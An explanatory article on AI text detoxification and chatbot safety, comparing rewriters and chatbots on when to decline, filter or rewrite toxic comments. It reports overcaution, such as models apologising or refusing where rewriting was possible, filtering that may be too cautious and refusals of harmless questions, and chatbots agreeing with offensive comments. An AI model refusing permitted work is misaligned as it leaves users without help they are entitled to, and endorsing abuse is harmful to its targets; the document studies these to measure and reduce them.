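A non-answer is the right output when removing the abuse from a text leaves nothing worth keeping. "Idiot idiot idiot" is an easy case, but a threat is harder because it has a meaning. Given the invented comment "I'm going to find you and break your legs", a rewriter could return "I intend to visit you and injure your legs", which is politer but still a threat. It could also return "I strongly disagree with you", which is harmless but isn't what the writer said. Withholding the comment and telling the writer why is better than either rewrite.

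### Polite versions that invent a meaning

*A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations* (Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2024) calls a text non-detoxifiable if nobody can remove its toxicity without changing its meaning. This definition covers threats as well as bare insults.

A polite version can be misleading. In one of their examples, a user complains about being suspended for telling a politician to kill herself. One of their models changed the reason to having "expressed my disagreement with a politician", so a reader would think the platform suspends people for disagreeing with politicians.

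Detoxification datasets often leave out such texts. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025) describes a dataset that keeps mildly toxic sentences and drops hate and personal attacks. PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024* (2024), like the 2025 competition, leaves out direct hate with no neutral content. This makes the task clearer, but a high score on such data doesn't show what a rewriter would do with a threat.

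The dataset card *en non detoxified* describes about 12,059 samples from the ParaDetox project that crowd workers said they couldn't detoxify. Some were negative but not toxic. The right output for those is the original text, so "can't detoxify" is too broad a label for deciding when to withhold a comment.

### A warning that the meaning has changed

DetoxLLM, built by Khondaker and colleagues, tries to rewrite every toxic text. It first explains why the text is toxic and then writes a harmless version. A separate detector, based on the small language model BERT, compares the two texts and warns the user if their meanings differ. ChatGPT wrote the rewrites in the training data and labelled whether each meant the same as its source.

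The detector classified 82.7% of test pairs correctly. The best general-purpose paraphrase detector in the comparison, another BERT model, reached 79.3%, so the special training helped only a little. The test may also have been too easy, because a detector could score well just by measuring how much the wording had changed. The detoxifiable pairs contained rewrites by people, who often just deleted a rude word, while the non-detoxifiable pairs contained rewrites by DetoxLLM's own model, which changes more of the wording.

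A detector with 83% accuracy would also give many false warnings if most comments were detoxifiable. If 100 of 1,000 comments were non-detoxifiable and the detector were right 83% of the time for both kinds, it would give 83 correct warnings and 153 false ones.

A correct warning that the meaning changed doesn't show why it changed. If a rewriter replaced the report of deleted files with a remark about museum opening hours, the detector should give the same warning as for a rewritten threat. But the rewriter should try again with the report and stop with the threat.

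### Apologies instead of rewrites

Khondaker and colleagues compared DetoxLLM with chat models of the time on comments from several platforms. The table includes Llama 2 Chat and an older rewriter trained on ParaDetox, with scores out of 100.

| Model | Style accuracy | Similarity | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 97.9 | 20.5 | 19.9 |
| DetoxLLM | 95.9 | 58.1 | 54.8 |
| ParaDetox model | 67.9 | 82.2 | 50.3 |

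Llama 2 Chat had the highest style accuracy because it often apologised instead of rewriting. It had particular trouble with toxic questions, which it tended to answer, and with lines from a conversation, which it tended to continue. Sometimes it apologised for its "previous response", as if the user had insulted it. Three worked examples in the prompt made refusals rarer but didn't stop them.

These results are from 2023 models, and newer chat models also refuse some rewriting requests. The results also depend on which comments are tested. On the ParaDetox test set, Llama 2 Chat had a J of 52.4, almost as high as DetoxLLM's 54.5.

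Human raters also judged the outputs for 200 texts. They first decided whether each text was detoxifiable and then used one of two scales.

| Text | Rating | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxifiable | A | Harmless, fluent and with the same meaning |
| Detoxifiable | B | As A, but with small language errors |
| Detoxifiable | C | Harmless, but with only part of the meaning |
| Detoxifiable | D | Toxic, different in meaning, a refusal, a copy or badly written |
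| Non-detoxifiable | N | Harmless, fluent and based on the text, even if the meaning changed |
| Non-detoxifiable | T | Toxic, a generic refusal, a copy or badly written |

For detoxifiable texts, 67.5% of DetoxLLM's outputs were rated A or B, compared with 40.6% for the ParaDetox model. For non-detoxifiable texts, Khondaker and colleagues report 55% less toxic output from DetoxLLM. This second result probably rests on few texts, because the percentages for detoxifiable texts fit a total of 160, which would leave only 40 non-detoxifiable ones. The T rating also covers abuse, refusals and copies, so it doesn't show which of these became rarer.

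Accepting a changed meaning makes sense if the writer sees DetoxLLM's warning and can reject the rewrite. It makes less sense when a platform posts the rewrite automatically, because the writer appears to have said something they didn't. A notice that the comment can't be posted would then be better, but a rater might give it a T as a generic refusal.

### Deciding before rewriting

A system can instead decide whether a comment is detoxifiable before trying to rewrite it. Ke, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *To Paraphrase or Not*, do this with a system called DID, which they tested on comments from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu and on Jigsaw's English comments. A language model receives the comment and its type of toxicity, such as harassment, and checks for three problems:

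- **Malicious intent:** the comment is so hostile that a harmless version couldn't keep its meaning.
- **Value depletion:** removing the toxicity would also remove the main point.
- **Semantic vacuity:** the comment is spam or gibberish.

DID filters out comments with any of these problems. For each remaining comment, it identifies what the writer meant and rewrites the text. If a classifier still labels the result toxic, DID uses a record of the failed attempt to check again whether the comment can be detoxified, then filters it out or tries again.

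With the model DeepSeek-R1, DID successfully rewrote 73.0% of the Xiaohongshu comments that counted as detoxifiable. Its overall success rate, which also counts correctly filtered comments, was 92.3%. A prompt that only asked DeepSeek-R1 to rewrite every comment scored 45.9% on both measures.

The two DID figures make it possible to estimate how much it filtered. The simple prompt's identical scores suggest that "detoxifiable" here means "not filtered by the system". If p is the success rate for those comments and f is the share filtered, and if every filtered comment counts as a success, the overall rate is

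d = f + (1 − f) · p, so f = (d − p) / (1 − p).

For DeepSeek-R1 on Xiaohongshu, f is (0.923 − 0.730) / (1 − 0.730), or about 72%. If some filtered comments didn't count as successes, the share must be higher. The table gives f for both datasets and both models that Ke and colleagues used.

| Data and model | Prompt alone: rewritten | DID: overall success | DID: filtered (estimate) | DID: rewritten (estimate) |
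|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaohongshu, DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 92% | 72% | 21% |
| Xiaohongshu, Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 77% | 41% | 37% |
| Jigsaw, DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 87% | 42% | 45% |
| Jigsaw, Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 95% | 67% | 29% |

By these estimates, DID successfully rewrote fewer comments than the simple prompt in all four tests, and its higher overall scores came from filtering. The filtering may have been right, because some of the simple prompt's harmless rewrites may contain an invented meaning. But we can't tell from the overall score whether the filtering was appropriate or too cautious unless people have labelled the comments independently.

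Ke and colleagues compared DID's decisions with human judgments on some Xiaohongshu comments and found good agreement, with a kappa of 0.80. But that figure can't hold for both models if one filtered 72% of the comments and the other 41%. On Jigsaw, Llama filtered more than DeepSeek-R1, so neither model consistently filters more.

### Changing the subject

A rewrite that changes the subject fails the task. *AMEND* (2026) guards against this by rejecting any candidate with a similarity below 0.72 or a fluency below 0.70, then ranking the rest by a weighted sum of scores. If the input is a pure insult, the only candidate to pass might be a near-copy of it, so this rule also needs a toxicity limit and an option to return nothing.

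A chatbot doesn't have to preserve anyone's text, so it can reasonably change the subject. Xu and colleagues (2020) added a safety classifier to BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot. If the classifier flagged either the user's message or the bot's draft, the bot suggested one of 1,087 safe topics. In other versions, the bot learned to change the subject or give a canned apology without a classifier during the conversation.

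They plotted each version's safety against its engagingness. To measure safety, people judged replies to 180 conversations designed to provoke abuse. To measure engagingness, people compared ordinary conversations and chose which bot they would rather talk to at length.

| Version | Safe replies | Preferred to original BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot | 55.0% | – |
| Best safety classifier, changes subject | 94.4% | 47% |
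| Classifier for sensitive topics, changes subject | 73.3% | 37% |
| Trained to change subject | 75.6% | 46% |
| Trained to give canned apology | Not rated | 40% |

With the best safety classifier, BlenderBot's share of safe replies rose from 55.0% to 94.4% with no clear loss of engagingness, as the 47–53 split in preferences wasn't statistically significant. The canned apology did significantly worse than the original, at 40–60, and Xu and colleagues suggest that a new topic is a better conversation starter.

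The engagingness result mainly shows that the classifier rarely interrupted harmless conversations. With the best classifier, the bot changed the subject in only 0.3% of its turns in ordinary chat, so most people who compared conversations wouldn't have seen it happen. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether people like being steered to another topic.

Training another version of the model to change the subject did not make it reliably safe when provoked. Xu and colleagues trained this version from scratch, and it changed the subject in 97.2% of a sample of Reddit conversations. A classifier flagged only 0.1% of its replies there, the best result in the comparison. But in conversations designed to provoke abuse, people judged only 68.3% of its replies safe.

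### When engaging means agreeing

Declining can be better than answering because a chatbot can endorse abuse without using any abusive words. In one test conversation, a user said they made fun of old people for being gross. The original BlenderBot agreed and mentioned going to the park with its dogs. The safer version offered to talk about the musician Gary Numan, which was odd but didn't endorse the insult.

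*Just Say No* (Baheti et al., 2021) measured this kind of agreement in ToxiChat, a set of 2,000 Reddit threads. People agreed with 42% of offensive comments but 13% of safe ones, perhaps because those who disagree with an offensive comment usually don't reply. DialoGPT and GPT-3, which had learned from online text, were almost twice as likely to agree with offensive comments as with safe ones.

Baheti and colleagues also had people judge several chatbots' replies to 250 offensive threads. BlenderBot's replies were offensive least often (13.6%) but agreed with the offensive comment most often (26.0%). So at least 12.4% of its replies agreed with an offensive comment without being rated offensive. A toxicity classifier that received only the reply would have little chance of catching these replies.

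Besides evading an offensive comment or agreeing with it, a chatbot can disagree. BlenderBot did so in 14.4% of its replies, more often than the other chatbots in that test. Baheti and colleagues argue against ending the conversation whenever a classifier flags a message, because classifiers flag many harmless ones. They would prefer a bot that avoids agreeing with offensive messages and, eventually, one that can calm the situation with a thoughtful objection.

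### Safe answers that still help

Declining has a drawback when a chatbot could have given a safe and useful answer. *Dialectics of Alignment* (Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides replies to risky questions into unsafe, safe but uninformative, and safe and informative. If a user asks how to dump industrial wastewater into a river, an unsafe reply explains how, a safe but uninformative one refuses, and a safe and informative one explains the harm and tries to dissuade the user.

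To train a model to give such replies, the researchers first trained small add-on modules on unsafe answers, then trained a router, which chooses modules for each token, on 800 safe and informative answers written by GPT-4. GPT-4 refused about 75% of the time even when asked for that kind of answer, so the researchers had to keep trying. For comparison, they trained a version whose modules had learned only a fixed refusal.

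GPT-4o judged whether each reply was safe and rated the safe ones from 1 to 10 for informativeness. The table gives the results for questions on the four topics used in training.

| Topic | Refusal version: safe | Refusal version: informativeness | Informative version: safe | Informative version: informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 100% | 5.0 | 79.8% | 7.2 |
| Drugs and weapons | 100% | 5.1 | 73.5% | 7.3 |
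| Economic crime | 100% | 5.2 | 86.9% | 7.8 |
| Psychological harm | 98.1% | 5.4 | 93.7% | 7.8 |

Informativeness rose by a similar amount across topics, 2.2 to 2.6 points, but safety fell by very different amounts. For psychological harm, the share of safe replies fell by 4.4 percentage points, and a refusal could leave a distressed person without help, so there is a good case for answering. For drugs and weapons, the share fell by 26.5 points, so refusing would often be the better choice with this model.

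Safety and informativeness can improve together. A version with 18 modules instead of four was safer and more informative on all four topics, with 85.3% safe replies and an informativeness of 8.0 for drugs and weapons.

The ratings need careful interpretation because 5 is neutral on the scale, so a model that always refuses gets about half marks for informativeness. The safety score also counts polite refusals as safe. Hashemzadeh and colleagues therefore measured separately how often models refused harmless questions, and their largest model refused 1.86% of these questions.

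Relevance alone would be a poor substitute for these scores. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) rated the severity and relevance of replies in the same conversations. Harmful compliance was the most relevant kind of reply, and generic refusals were the least relevant.

### Counting two kinds of error

To score non-answers fairly, a developer should have people label the test comments before the system runs, marking whether each one has something worth keeping or warrants a non-answer. If people see the outputs first, they may excuse a refusal by deciding that the comment had nothing worth keeping. Comments the labellers disagree on can go in a separate group, as can harmless comments that need no rewriting.

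The developer can then calculate two error rates:

- **Unwarranted non-answers:** the share of comments worth keeping that received a stock reply, a refusal, a platitude or nothing.
- **Unwarranted rewrites:** the share of comments warranting a non-answer that the system rewrote anyway.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 toxic comments have something worth keeping and the other 100 are pure insults or threats. The table gives illustrative counts for four systems.

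| System | Unwarranted non-answers | Unwarranted rewrites | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives a stock reply | 900 of 900 (100%) | 0 of 100 (0%) | 900 |
| Always rewrites | 0 of 900 (0%) | 100 of 100 (100%) | 100 |
| Cautious | 270 of 900 (30%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 275 |
| Selective | 27 of 900 (3%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 47 |

Comments that warrant a non-answer are rare, so the system that always rewrites looks better in the total than the cautious one, even though it rewrites every threat.

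The overall share of non-answers is also a poor measure of whether they are warranted. The selective system gives 107 non-answers, 27 of them unwarranted. A system that gave 107 non-answers at random would have the same share, but about 96 of them would be unwarranted. It would also rewrite about 89 of the insults and threats.

The developer still needs to check the warranted rewrites for toxicity and meaning, for example with J, because the two rates don't measure their quality. A toxic near-copy of a comment worth keeping, for instance, doesn't count as a non-answer. The J average should exclude warranted non-answers, because their low similarity would lower the score even though the decision was correct.

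Whether the cautious or the selective system is better depends on how harmful each error is. If an unwarranted rewrite is k times as harmful as an unwarranted non-answer, the cautious system's total harm is 270 + 5k and the selective system's is 27 + 20k. The cautious system is better only if k is above about 16, meaning that rewriting one threat or insult does more harm than losing 16 comments worth keeping.
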